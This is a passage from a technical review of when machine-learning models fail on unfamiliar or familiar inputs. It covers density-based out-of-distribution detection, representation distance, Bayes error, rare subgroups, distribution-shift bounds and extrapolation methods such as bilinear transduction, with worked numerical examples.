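Part of the explanation is that, in many dimensions, the region of highest density can contain very little of the probability. A standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but almost every draw lands about 55 units away because there is so little volume near the centre. Foreign data that vary less around the same average lie closer to the centre and get a higher density than the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the density gap between image collections partly to such differences in average and variance.

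A *typicality test* therefore flags unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. Other fixes correct for the image's complexity or divide one likelihood by another. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that all these methods still reduce the model to one or a few numbers based on its likelihood.

Le Lan and Dinh identify a deeper problem, which remains even if the density model is perfect. If a reversible function f changes the coordinates of a one-dimensional input, the new density is

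p(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

so stretching a region lowers its density and compressing a region raises it. Suppose the factory records the square of each width, x², instead of the width. The density becomes 0.25/(2x), which is 0.125 for a 1 cm part and 0.025 for a 5 cm part. A threshold of 0.05 would now reject every part wider than 2.5 cm, which is half of the training distribution, although all those parts had the same density in centimetres. The gap between 2 and 3 cm is still a gap, because its density was zero and stays zero. A continuous, reversible change of coordinates never moves an input across the true edge of the support, but it can move it across a density threshold.

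Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for a distribution with positive density everywhere in a convex space, a suitable choice of coordinates can make the density uniform or rank the inputs by density in almost any order. They argue that ordinary pixel values are also an arbitrary choice of coordinates, because they depend on the camera and the processing. In one of their examples, a picture consists of near-black pixels and a few white ones. The white pixels look anomalous, but their colours fall within such a tiny range that their density equals that of the black pixels. A density threshold instead flags a particular shade of dark grey.

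Density is the right score when the foreign inputs are spread uniformly. The best way to separate two groups is to rank inputs by the ratio of their densities, p(x | foreign)/p(x | familiar), and Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) show in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that under this assumption the ranking depends only on the familiar density. Whether the foreign inputs are uniform depends on the coordinates used to describe them. When they estimated density in ResNet-18's features instead of in pixels, a density model fitted to CIFAR-10 separated its images from those of CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.869. With the roles reversed, the AUROC was 0.731. The foreign images were OOS or OOD, depending on whether their classes belong to the task.

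Li and colleagues use the same ratio to argue that a better density model can be a worse detector. Suppose that familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of about 0.86. If you move the model's centre far to the left, its density falls steadily from left to right across both groups, and the AUROC rises to about 0.92. With real data, they found that deliberately worsening a density model of ImageNet features steadily improved detection. But the improvement in the bell-curve example depends on knowing where the foreign inputs lie. If they were centred on −2, the shifted model would score about 0.08, while the perfect one would still score 0.86.

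Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, so how badly they restore an image can be used instead of density to flag unfamiliar inputs. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows that even an ideal diffusion model can have a lower average error on images from a different distribution than on images like its training data. Its average error on these foreign images is the error that a model trained on them would still make, plus a penalty for using the wrong model. Suppose that the unavoidable error is 10 for familiar images and 4 for simpler foreign ones. If the penalty is 3, the foreign images have a total error of 7, so they look more familiar than the training data. For example, a model trained on celebrity faces restored house numbers so plausibly that the two groups' scores overlapped substantially.

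### Distance in a learned representation

Bonnasse-Gahot's results suggest treating an input as covered if it is close to some training example. Distance between raw images is a poor measure of closeness, because shifting a picture by one pixel can change thousands of pixel values without changing what it depicts. Developers therefore often measure distance in a *representation*, the list of numbers that a layer of a trained network computes from the input.

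The details a representation keeps depend on how the network learned it. According to *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025), a network learns a representation from the association between the input and a second variable, such as a label, a caption or a version of the text with some words masked. Training doesn't require the network to keep details that don't help with that association. For instance, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it photographs of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', because training hadn't required the network to tell them apart.

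This makes distance a one-sided test. If the representation is a continuous function of the input, every input inside the training support has a representation inside the support of the training representations. An input whose representation falls outside that support must therefore be out-of-support, but one whose representation falls inside may be out-of-support too. Suppose the factory model's representation includes a part's width but not its material. A steel part 4 cm wide then has the same representation as an aluminium part of that width, although the training data contain no steel parts that wide. This is harmless if the response depends only on width, but if it also depends on material, the model can be wrong about the steel part without the distance revealing it.

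*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* tested how much such choices matter. Each test withheld all materials with a certain element, a certain row or column of the periodic table, or a certain crystal symmetry. The data came from three databases with between 76,000 and a million entries. The main task was to predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. In one database, a neural network called ALIGNN achieved an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that withheld one element, and a simpler tree-based model did so in 68%. (An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.)

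To see which test materials the training data covered, the researchers projected the representations onto two dimensions and estimated the density of the training materials there. They counted a test material as covered if the density at its position was above 0.001.

| Withheld materials | Share covered by the training data |
|---|---|
| Any element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
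| Five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

All of these materials are out-of-support by their lists of elements, but accuracy varied with how well the training data covered them in the representation. R² was above 0.9 for the covered oxygen compounds and close to 0 for the rest. More training data reduced the error on well-covered tests, but in the hydrogen test, the average error became five times larger when the training set grew from 10,000 to a million materials.

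ALIGNN and the tree-based models represent an atom by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so an element missing from the training data can have values between those of its neighbours. A language model in the same study received the elements' symbols as text, which doesn't encode how similar the elements are. This may be why it did worst in most of the tests that withheld one element.

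The edge in this study is still approximate because it depends on a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances, and on a density threshold that the researchers chose. Some materials in dense regions had large errors, and some in sparse regions had small ones. The method is more useful for judging whether a whole test set is really new than for judging a single material.

### Models trained on very large corpora

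A language model's training corpus may include much of the public web, and outsiders often can't inspect it. Since text is discrete, one could try to define the support as the set of sequences with positive probability, but the corpus contains very little of that set. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, and a corpus of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10¹³ of them. Almost any new paragraph, even an ordinary one, is missing from the corpus.

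The support is useful only if it consists of regions of similar texts, and deciding which texts are similar again requires choosing a representation. Le Lan and Dinh note that for discrete inputs, choices such as how to split text into tokens determine which inputs count as the same. For example, if a program reduces "running" and "ran" to "run", a sentence that was new only because of its verb form may match one in the corpus.

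A larger corpus still has chance gaps, but in rarer material. A pattern with a probability of one in ten trillion has a 37% chance of never appearing in ten trillion independent draws. Many web pages are copies of others, so the real chance of a gap is higher than it would be with independent draws.

Many models also have more than one training support, because developers often pretrain a network on a huge general collection and then fit it to a task with a smaller labelled set. Li and colleagues tested DINOv2, an image model pretrained on internet-scale data, with ImageNet as the familiar set and photographs of other classes as the unfamiliar one. Even a classifier trained on labelled examples of both sets fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC when it used DINOv2's features. But DINOv2's pretraining data may well have contained photographs like those in the unfamiliar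 set. Such a photograph would be inside the pretraining support and outside the support of the labelled data, so anyone who calls it out-of-support has to specify which training data they mean.

Li and colleagues found that larger models separated the two sets better, but the improvement with size was slow. A possible reason, from Zhai, is that making a model larger brings it closer to the best representation for its training association, but with diminishing returns, and further progress requires a better association. For example, if captions never mention the brand of a scanner, training on more captions of the same kind will do little to help the network distinguish brands.

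When the corpus is secret, an evaluator can test the model on documents written after the training cutoff, which rules out exact copies. These documents may still be within the support, since a new article about an old subject may closely resemble thousands of earlier ones. Training a model on a corpus with a known omission, as the materials researchers did, is more reliable. For the largest models, usually only the developers can afford to do this.

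## Why do models fail on inputs like those they were trained on?

A prediction can be wrong even when the input is well inside the training support. The table lists five causes. "Stated uncertainty" means any probability or error bar attached to a prediction. This includes the disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting points.

| Cause | Does more data of the same kind help? | Does stated uncertainty rise? |
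|---|---|---|
| Noisy or ambiguous answers | no | usually, as noise |
| Overlapping classes | no, but another feature might | usually, as noise |
| Rare groups | yes, but slowly | not reliably |
| Neighbours with conflicting answers | only if the answer changes abruptly with the input | as noise, but ensembles may agree |
| Imperfect fit | partly | often as noise, but ensembles may agree |

### Noisy answers and overlapping classes

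Suppose a task has two classes, and η(x) is the probability that an input x has the label 1. The best possible classifier picks the likelier label, so it is wrong on x with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). The average over all inputs is the *Bayes error*:

Bayes error = E[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))]

No model can have an average error rate below the Bayes error, as Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama explain in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025). In one of their examples, the classes don't overlap but a fixed share of the labels is wrong at random. If that share is 10%, the Bayes error is also 10%. When the wrong labels are clerical mistakes, the model may be right in many of the cases that count as errors. Taking a majority vote of three independent labellers would reduce the share of wrong labels from 10% to 2.8%.

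More labelled examples can't remove the errors caused by overlapping classes. Suppose two equally common classes follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best rule splits them at 1 and is wrong about 16% of the time. More examples would not lower that error rate, though a second measurement of each input might separate the classes.

The Bayes error also depends on how people label the images. CIFAR-10's creators found photographs by searching for class names, then shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. For CIFAR-10H, between 47 and 63 people later labelled each shrunken test image, which is harder than labelling the full-size photograph. Ushio and colleagues report that the Bayes error estimated from these later labels is higher than an existing model's error on the original labels. The estimate applies to the later labelling process, so the model had not beaten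 the Bayes error for the original labels.

A well-fitted classifier gives probabilities near 50% where the classes overlap, so its uncertainty is higher for ambiguous inputs. The usual check is *calibration*, which requires predictions made with 80% confidence to be right 80% of the time. This check is weak because, as Ushio and colleagues point out, a model can pass it by using the overall frequency of the class as its predicted probability for every input, which doesn't show which inputs are ambiguous.

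### Rare groups

Training usually minimises average error, and a small group contributes little to the average. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) gives the example of a medical model that does well on a disease overall but consistently fails on a rare subtype. The subtype is in-distribution because the training distribution includes it, but the model may have been trained on only a few cases.

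Average scores can hide such gaps, even large ones. In *CIFA* (2026), an audit of face-analysis models, one model was right on 92.34% of photographs overall but only 65.91% in its worst subgroup. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found consistently poorer results for younger and older patients, who were under-represented in the training data. It is unclear whether all the test X-rays were in-distribution, because they came from three collections.

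Facts that follow no pattern are an extreme case, because each one is effectively its own group. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, the pretrained model can be expected to make up answers for at least 20% of birthday facts, even if the data contain no errors.

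More examples from the rare group help, but random sampling collects them slowly. A group that makes up 1% of the data gains ten examples for every thousand collected, so looking for its members directly is more efficient.

A model's stated uncertainty is an unreliable guide to rare groups. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) reports that networks process examples from rare subgroups much as they process truly ambiguous inputs. A developer who deletes "noisy" examples from the training data may therefore delete the few examples from a rare group. The members of an ordinary ensemble all learn from the same few examples, so their disagreement doesn't show how predictions would change with different training data. In *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained networks on 20 freshly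 drawn training sets from a one-dimensional problem, with ten random starts for each set. The predictions varied more than the disagreement within an ordinary ensemble suggested.

### Neighbours with conflicting answers

Suppose the factory buys the original alloy and the stiffer one in equal amounts but doesn't record which part is made of which. The training data then contain responses of 16 and 19.2 for apparently identical parts 4 cm wide. A model that minimises squared error predicts the mean, 17.6, and is wrong by 1.6 for every part of that width. With more records of the same kind, the prediction would stay at 17.6, but recording the alloy would remove the error.

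Neighbouring examples can also conflict because the correct answer itself changes abruptly. In the test function with a drop at 2.25, the correct value is about 5.0 at 2.24 and −14.9 at 2.26. A smooth model trained on examples from both sides of the drop will err near it, and more examples there will narrow the range of inputs where it errs.

Thiagarajan and colleagues say that conflicts between neighbours are one reason a model can have low uncertainty but make larger errors than usual. In the alloy example, every member of an ensemble would learn to predict about 17.6, so they would agree. A model that also predicts the spread of responses could do better, because it would learn a standard deviation of 1.6 and output it as noise.

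*Data-SUITE* (Seedat, Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) also looks for problems in the data, but without using any predictor. It compresses each record and then predicts a range for every feature from the compressed version, using conformal prediction to set the width. It marks a value outside its range as "inconsistent" and a feature with a wide range as "uncertain". The aim is to find ID records on which any model trained on the same data is likely to do badly. But the method does not use the answers, so it could not detect the conflict between the alloys.

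### Imperfect fit

Even with no noise and no conflicts, a model may be unable to match the true curve. Many neural networks are *piecewise linear*, meaning their output consists of straight pieces joined at breakpoints. A straight piece can't follow a curve exactly, and Rocha and colleagues calculate how far off it will be.

Take two correct points on the curve x², at widths a and b, and join them with a straight line. At any width x between them, the line is too high by (x − a)(b − x). This gap is largest in the middle, where it equals h²/4 if h is the distance b − a. For the widths 3 and 4, the line gives 12.5 at 3.5 cm, and the correct response is 12.25. For any smooth curve f, the corresponding bound is

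error ≤ h² max|f″| / 8

where f″, the second derivative, measures how sharply the curve bends. For x² it is 2 everywhere, which gives h²/4 again. Halving the distance between the points divides the maximum error by four but never makes it zero.

You can halve the maximum error by letting the line miss the correct points. If you lower the line between 3 and 4 by 0.125, it is 0.125 too low at both ends and 0.125 too high in the middle. No straight piece of that length can do better on x², so the smallest possible maximum error is h² f″/16.

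Rocha and colleagues compared the maximum errors of trained networks with both figures, using three runs at each of eight sizes. The maximum error was between 1.3 and 14.9 times the smallest possible value, and in 23 of the 24 runs it was also larger than the error of lines drawn through correct points. The h²/8 bound is therefore not guaranteed to hold for a trained network, because the network's pieces need not pass through any correct point. In a separate demonstration, a network with twelve hidden units approximated a circle of radius 1 with a twelve-cornered polygon whose radius was wrong by up to 0.08.

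Small networks of a fixed size were trained on x² between −3 and 3. With 5 training points the error was 0.399, and with 150 it was 0.052. The number of breakpoints in use rose only from 10 to 12, the most the network could have, so most of the improvement came from placing them better. Twelve breakpoints make thirteen pieces, which by the h² f″/16 formula have a maximum error of at least 0.027 over this range. A maximum error below that requires a larger network, however much data there is.

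The number of pieces needed grows quickly with the number of features. For an error of ε, each piece must be about √ε wide in every direction, so d features require on the order of ε^(−d/2) pieces. With six features, an error of 0.01 requires about a million pieces. This count assumes a curve that bends in every direction, and many real tasks are simpler.

Error from poor fit is often counted as noise in the data. When a model predicts both a mean and a variance, the variance it learns includes the squared error of its mean. In the height example, where the noise variance was 36 and the prediction was 2 cm off, the model would learn a variance of 40 and report all of it as noise. Jiménez and colleagues showed this by training an ensemble on a curve that oscillates quickly in a region with almost no noise. The networks all missed the oscillations in the same way, so the ensemble overstated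 the noise while its estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low. The inputs were ID, and a user would have concluded from these estimates that neither more data nor a better model would help there.

### When the mix of inputs changes

In an in-support shift, the model's error on each input stays the same, but the average changes because some inputs become more common. Let p be the training density and q the density in deployment. If the density ratio q(x)/p(x) is never more than some number κ, then

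deployed risk = ∫ q(x) R(x) dx ≤ κ ∫ p(x) R(x) dx = κ × training risk

Netanyahu and colleagues prove this for any non-negative loss, provided the correct answer for each input stays the same. "Training risk" here means the expected loss on new inputs from the training distribution, which can be higher than the loss on the training examples. When 90% of the factory's orders were for wide parts, the largest ratio was 1.8, so the average error could rise by at most a factor of 1.8.

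Now suppose a classifier has an overall error of 2%, and a group that makes up 5% of the data has an error of 20%. That group accounts for one percentage point of the total (5% of 20%). The other point is spread over the remaining 95% of inputs, whose error is therefore 1/0.95, or about 1.05%. If the group grows to half of deployment while the inputs within each group stay the same, which *ProME* (2026) calls *subpopulation shift*, the overall error becomes

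0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1.05% ≈ 10.5%

The group is now ten times as common, so κ is 10 and the bound is 20%. The bound is higher than the actual error because it allows for the worst case, in which all the model's errors are on the growing group. If the model had an error of 40% on that group and none on everyone else, the overall error would again be 2% in training and exactly 20% in deployment.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) points out that the direction of the shift also matters. If the group disappeared from deployment, the error would fall to 1.05%. Testing on the original mix can't reveal either change without separate results for each group.

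The bound weakens as the group becomes rarer in training. Here the overall training error is always 2%, and the group always makes up half of deployment:

| Group's share of training data | κ | Bound on deployed error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 20% |
| 1% | 50 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1,000% |
| 0% | infinite | none |

An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound no longer restricts it once κ reaches 50, even though the group is still inside the training support. If the group's share of the training data is zero, the group is outside the support, and the training risk contains no information about it.

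### A weaker condition than a bounded ratio

A tiny region can make κ infinite. But if only one part in a thousand is 7 cm wide and the rest are distributed as in training, a classifier's error rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) use a condition that ignores such small regions. They choose a tolerance ε, such as 1%, and consider every set of inputs that makes up at least that share of deployment. For each set, they divide its probability in training by its probability in deployment, and r is the smallest result. In the example, with ε at 1%, r is about 0.9, because parts of ordinary width make up at least nine tenths of any such set.

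A classifier that is wrong on 1% of deployed inputs must therefore be wrong on at least 0.9% of training inputs, and a large enough training sample would almost certainly reveal those errors. The number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/(rε), so an r of 0.9 requires only slightly more examples than an r of 1, while an r of 0.01 requires about a hundred times as many. This result assumes that the model fits every training example and that some rule it could learn is exactly right. Another version allows noisy labels, but its bound divides the error of even the best rules by r. Both versions limit only the average error, so the classifier could still be wrong on every 7 cm part.

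If half of the parts are 7 cm wide, r is zero and the guarantee disappears. Aaronson and colleagues therefore relax the condition further, requiring training and deployment to overlap only on the features that affect the correct answer or the model's prediction. If the factory starts painting its parts for the first time, every painted part is out-of-support, but the guarantee still holds as long as paint affects neither the correct answer nor the prediction.

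The model's own features have to be included because training may not reveal a bad rule. If the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph of a cat or dog, a classifier could learn a rule that swaps the two answers whenever that pixel is yellow. This rule would fit the training data perfectly but be wrong on every photograph with a yellow top-left pixel. Aaronson and colleagues favour *sparse* rules, which use few features, because fewer features then have to overlap.

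They tried the idea on US census data by predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained a model on Californians and tested it on Texans, with a penalty that controlled how many of 711 columns the model used. Accuracy in Texas, averaged over the two income classes, peaked at 86.8% with about 100 columns and fell to 77.3% with about 700. Accuracy on other Californians was about 87.6% with either number of columns, so a test in California would not have revealed the problem. It is unclear how many of the Texan records were out-of-support. The experiment compared the two states one column at a time, but the theorem requires the relevant features to overlap jointly.

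That requirement does not cover the case where a large share of inputs have new values of a relevant feature, as the 7 cm parts do. It also does not cover the case where a large share of inputs are out-of-combination, such as 4 cm steel parts, and both width and material affect the response.

An OOD detector would not help with most of the errors in this section. In the rare-group example, a detector that rejected exactly the inputs outside the training support would reject nothing, and the error would stay at 10.5%. The prediction for a 4 cm part in the unrecorded alloy is wrong even though the part has hundreds of close neighbours in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs can also be predictable. Rocha and colleagues constructed a case in which the training data determine the answers for many inputs far from the training data.

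## When can a model be right outside its training support?

The factory's training parts are 0 to 2 cm or 3 to 5 cm wide, and the response is x², where x is the width in cm. A model that joins the two groups with a straight line from (2, 4) to (3, 9) predicts 6.5 for a part 2.5 cm wide. The correct response is 6.25, so the model is nearly right about an out-of-support (OOS) part.

Now suppose the response is 20 lower for widths between 2.25 and 2.75 cm, similar to the drop in Thiagarajan and colleagues' test function. The training data are unchanged, so the model still predicts 6.5, but the correct response is now −13.75 and the error is 20.25. An ensemble might not reveal the problem, because its members could all interpolate almost linearly across the gap and predict about 6.5. Someone who thought both responses possible could predict the midpoint, −3.75, and be wrong by 10 either way,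 while any other prediction would be wrong by more than 10 in one of the two cases.

The prediction of 6.5 is safe only under an assumption about the gap. If the curve's second derivative never exceeds 2 in magnitude there, the error bound for a straight line, h² max|f″| / 8, limits the error to 0.25 for a gap 1 cm wide, which is exactly the error in the case without the drop. The drop violates this assumption. Nobody can tell from the training data alone whether the assumption holds, but someone who knows the physics of the part might be able to.

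### Straight lines in the tail

In a tail there are data on one side only, so the same assumption gives a weaker guarantee. The curve x² has a slope of 10 at 5 cm. A line continuing from there at that slope predicts 25 + 10 × 2 = 45 for a 7 cm part, but the correct response is 49. If the second derivative is at most 2, the line's error can reach d² at d cm from the data, which is 4 at 7 cm and 9 at 8 cm. This line is idealised, because a trained model won't have exactly the right slope at the edge of the data. For example, a line through the correct points at 4.5 and 5 cm has a slope of 9.5 and predicts 44 at 7 cm.

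Many neural networks continue in straight lines outside their training data. A *ReLU* unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input on unchanged, so a network of such units is piecewise linear. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that the network's predictions approach a straight line along any ray from the origin. The gap between the slope and its final value shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The theorem covers two-layer networks trained with squared loss, in an idealised limit where the network is infinitely wide and each training step is infinitesimally small. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range also had an R² above 0.99.

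A network whose predictions continue in straight lines can be right far from its data only if the correct answer also follows a straight line in that direction. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks failed outside the support on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions but did well on linear ones. Success on linear functions also depends on the training data. In the same idealised setting, they prove that the network learns a linear function everywhere, given enough examples, if the training support contains a connected region that extends in every direction from the origin, such as a cube centred there. When they held one feature constant in the training data or restricted some features to negative values, the errors outside the support were much larger.

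Other types of unit fail differently. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on x² between −3 and 3 and tested them outside that range. The predictions of a network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off in both directions, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The predictions of a network of GELU units, which are smooth relatives of ReLU and common in language models, grew in nearly straight lines. At x = 200, this network predicted about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

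A ReLU network trained on |x| over a range that includes the corner at zero is right at any distance from that range, because |x| consists of two straight pieces and the data include parts of both. A sawtooth with fifty teeth also consists of straight pieces, but a network trained on three teeth will not reproduce the other 47. Rocha and colleagues therefore require that the network can represent the rule exactly and that the data contain every corner.

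Developers can sometimes build the shape of the target function into the network. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network of units that square their input continued a quadratic function correctly, but a four-layer network did not, because stacking the units produces higher powers. For tasks on graphs, such as finding the shortest path, they built the non-linear step into the network so that it had only linear steps to learn. These networks predicted well on graphs larger than any in training, but building them required knowing which non-linear step the task needed.

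### What the training data must reveal

Two rules can be almost identical on the training data and very different elsewhere. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares sin(x) with a polynomial approximation of it:

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial differ by at most 0.007. At 2π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. The paper points out that infinitely many rules agree to within any fixed tolerance on any finite training range and differ arbitrarily outside it.

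One remedy is to give the model sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x. Then x = 2π + 1 gives the model the same inputs as x = 1, which is inside the training range, so extrapolation becomes interpolation. This choice of features adds information that the data lacked, namely that the function repeats every 2π. That information may be false, and if the polynomial was the true rule, the model will be wrong at 2π.

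Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, prove a limit for classifiers with two labels. The inputs form an infinite list, like the whole numbers, and the correct rule belongs to a known class of at least three rules. The test distribution gives every input a positive probability. Then there is a training distribution with infinite support and an ε > 0 such that, for any learning method and any number of examples, some rule in the class gives the method a test error above ε with probability at least one half.

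The proof uses the fact that, with three rules and only two labels, at least two of the rules must agree on any given input. Since there are infinitely many inputs, some pair of rules agrees on infinitely many of them. Suppose the training distribution covers only those inputs. Every training set then has the same labels whichever of the two rules is correct, so the learner returns the same classifier for both. Wherever the two rules disagree, the classifier's prediction is wrong under one of them. Its errors under the two rules add up to at least the test probability of the inputs on which they disagree, so at least one of the errors is at least half that probability.

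For example, the rules "n is even" and "n is divisible by 4" agree on every odd number and every multiple of 4. A learner could train on a billion such numbers without learning how to label 2, 6 or 10, where the rules disagree. If numbers like these make up 20% of the test, any classifier has an error of at least 10% under one of the two rules. The midpoint prediction in the factory's gap was wrong by half the drop for the same reason.

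The theorem doesn't apply to every training distribution. Yang and colleagues show that if the class is finite and every input has a positive training probability, enough examples will identify the rule. Suppose there are M rules, and any two of them disagree on inputs with a total training probability of at least α. The chance that n examples fail to separate some pair is at most M(M − 1)(1 − α)ⁿ. With ten rules, an α of 1% and 1,000 examples, this is about 0.4%. A learner can also succeed with a smaller support, as long as every pair of rules disagrees on at least one input in it.

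Restricting the class of possible rules can help a model handle sequences longer than those it was trained on. A model trained on five-digit addition often fails on six-digit numbers, which are OOS. But Yang and colleagues cite an earlier result about rules that a simple machine with at most q internal states can apply by reading a string one symbol at a time. The labels of all strings up to length 2q − 2 determine such a rule for every length. For ten states, that means all strings of up to 18 symbols. This guarantee covers only length. The same paper shows that for any class of three or more rules and any number of training inputs, some choice of those inputs leaves two of the rules indistinguishable. A model that handles longer strings may therefore still fail on harder problems of the same length.

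### Filling in a missing combination

An out-of-combination input has familiar features in a new pairing, so other pairings may contain information about it. Suppose the factory has tested three kinds of part:

| | 1 cm wide | 4 cm wide |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 1 | 16 |
| Steel | 1.2 | ? |

If steel multiplies the response by a fixed factor, the missing entry is 1.2 × 16 = 19.2. If steel adds a fixed amount, it is 16 + 0.2 = 16.2. Both rules fit the three known entries, so the answer depends on which one the modeller assumes. If the data contained only narrow steel parts and wide aluminium ones, even assuming a fixed factor wouldn't be enough, because the modeller couldn't work out the factor from those data.

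The multiplying rule gives a table of *rank* 1, which means that each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column. A table has rank p if p is the smallest number of such products that can be summed to give every entry. The adding rule gives a table of rank 2, which requires a larger block of known entries to fill in.

Netanyahu and colleagues use this idea for inputs in a tail. Their method, *bilinear transduction*, describes each input x by a training example x′, called the *anchor*, and the difference Δ = x − x′. For example, a part 7 cm wide can be described as a 4 cm anchor plus a 3 cm difference. The training data include pairs of parts that differ by 3 cm, such as 1 and 4, and pairs with an anchor of 4, such as 4 and 4.5. No pair has both, because no training part is 7 cm wide. The unfamiliar width is therefore a new combination of a familiar anchor and a familiar difference.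 Thiagarajan and colleagues also use anchors, to estimate uncertainty.

The method then assumes that the correct answer has low rank in these two quantities:

h(x) = f₁(Δ)g₁(x′) + … + fₚ(Δ)gₚ(x′)

The factory's response satisfies this with three products, because (x′ + Δ)² = x′² + 2x′Δ + Δ². For an anchor x′ = 4 and a difference Δ = 3, the products sum to the correct value, 16 + 24 + 9 = 49, while the straight line gave 45.

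In practice, the functions f and g are neural networks. During training, they learn to predict each example from each of the other examples and the difference between the two. For a new input, the method picks an anchor at random from the training examples whose difference from the input is close to a difference seen in training.

Netanyahu and colleagues prove a bound on the error under three assumptions:

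- The training pairs cover three blocks of a table like the one above, and the test pairs may also fall in the fourth. A number κ measures how well they cover the blocks, and a smaller κ is better.
- The correct answer has the low-rank form, and its size never exceeds M.
- The p products are really distinct within the block where both anchors and differences are familiar. A number σ² measures how far they are from being redundant.

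If the loss is the squared error and the training risk is at most σ²/(4κ), then

test risk ≤ training risk × κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴)

For example, if κ is 3 and both M and σ are 1, the multiplier is 585. A training risk of 0.0001 then guarantees a test risk below 0.06. The multiplier is large but finite, whereas the bound based on the density ratio is infinite for any OOS input.

All the experiments tested OOS inputs. On functions of one variable, the method accurately extended repeating patterns, including one that grew as it repeated, but it did much worse on a polynomial. Netanyahu and colleagues attribute its success to the low rank of periodic functions. This is probably only part of the explanation, since polynomials can also have low rank (one of degree k needs only k + 1 products). Low rank means that suitable functions f and g exist, but the networks still have to learn them.

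They also ran tests on simulated robots and on predicting where to grasp an object. For the robots, the error is the distance from the goal at the end of the attempt.

| Task | New at test time | Linear model | Standard network | Bilinear transduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | goals on the other side | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Push an object | goals on the other side | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.020 |
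| Strike a ball | much lighter balls | 0.609 | 0.469 | 0.149 |
| Move a ball with a robot hand | goals in a new region | 0.337 | 0.331 | 0.147 |
| Choose a grasp point | new angles, positions and sizes | 0.143 | 0.118 | 0.018 |

For reaching, a linear model did equally well, so the method was unnecessary. For pushing, the method's error was less than a tenth of the standard network's. The method also reduced error for the robot hand, but the error was still about four times that of the expert demonstrations. Keeping the anchors but replacing the products with a standard network gave much worse results on all five tasks, which suggests that the low-rank form matters as well as the anchors.

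The method's range is limited because the difference between a new input and a training input must be similar to differences seen in training. In the one-variable tests, predictions were accurate for only one training width beyond the data. The largest difference in the factory's data is 5 cm, so the method could reach 10 cm at most. The method also needs a representation in which subtracting one input from another is meaningful. For the grasping task, the researchers had to compress each object's shape into a short list of numbers.

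*Known Unknowns* (2025) applied the method to materials and molecules whose property values lie outside the training range. This criterion concerns the outputs, so it is unclear how many of the inputs were out of support. The paper acknowledges that the theoretical guarantees may not fully apply.

*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* shows that training data in which only one feature varies at a time can be enough to determine the answers for new combinations of feature values, provided the data cover the full range of each feature. The method also uses the noise in the answers, which must affect different interactions between features in different ways. This assumption fails if the noise affects two interactions in proportion to each other.

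### Very smooth functions

We can also rule out surprises outside the support by assuming that the correct answer is a *holomorphic* function of the inputs, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series, even if the inputs are complex numbers. If two holomorphic functions agree exactly on an interval, they agree everywhere that both are defined, so the hidden drop in the factory's gap would be impossible.

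Exact data on a short interval would therefore determine the whole function, but if the data contain small errors, two functions can both fit them and still differ greatly elsewhere. The sine and its polynomial approximation, for example, are both holomorphic and nearly agree on the interval, but they differ greatly far from it. A polynomial of degree 10 can stay between −0.001 and 0.001 from x = −1 to x = 1 and still reach 7.6 at x = 1.5.

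Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, give conditions under which extrapolation is stable. The training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 in each variable, and the test inputs can come from anywhere in a larger box. With m noise-free examples, the largest error anywhere in the box is, with high probability, at most proportional to

(m / log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p)

The number p lies between 0 and 1. It is smaller, and the error falls faster, when the function is increasingly smooth in its later variables. For p = 1/2 the exponent is −1, so with ten times as many examples the bound falls by a factor of about ten, ignoring the logarithm. The bound is on the largest error, so it holds for every input in the box and for any mix of test inputs from it, even if all of them are OOS. Earlier bounds add a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions,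 and that penalty doesn't shrink as the training set grows.

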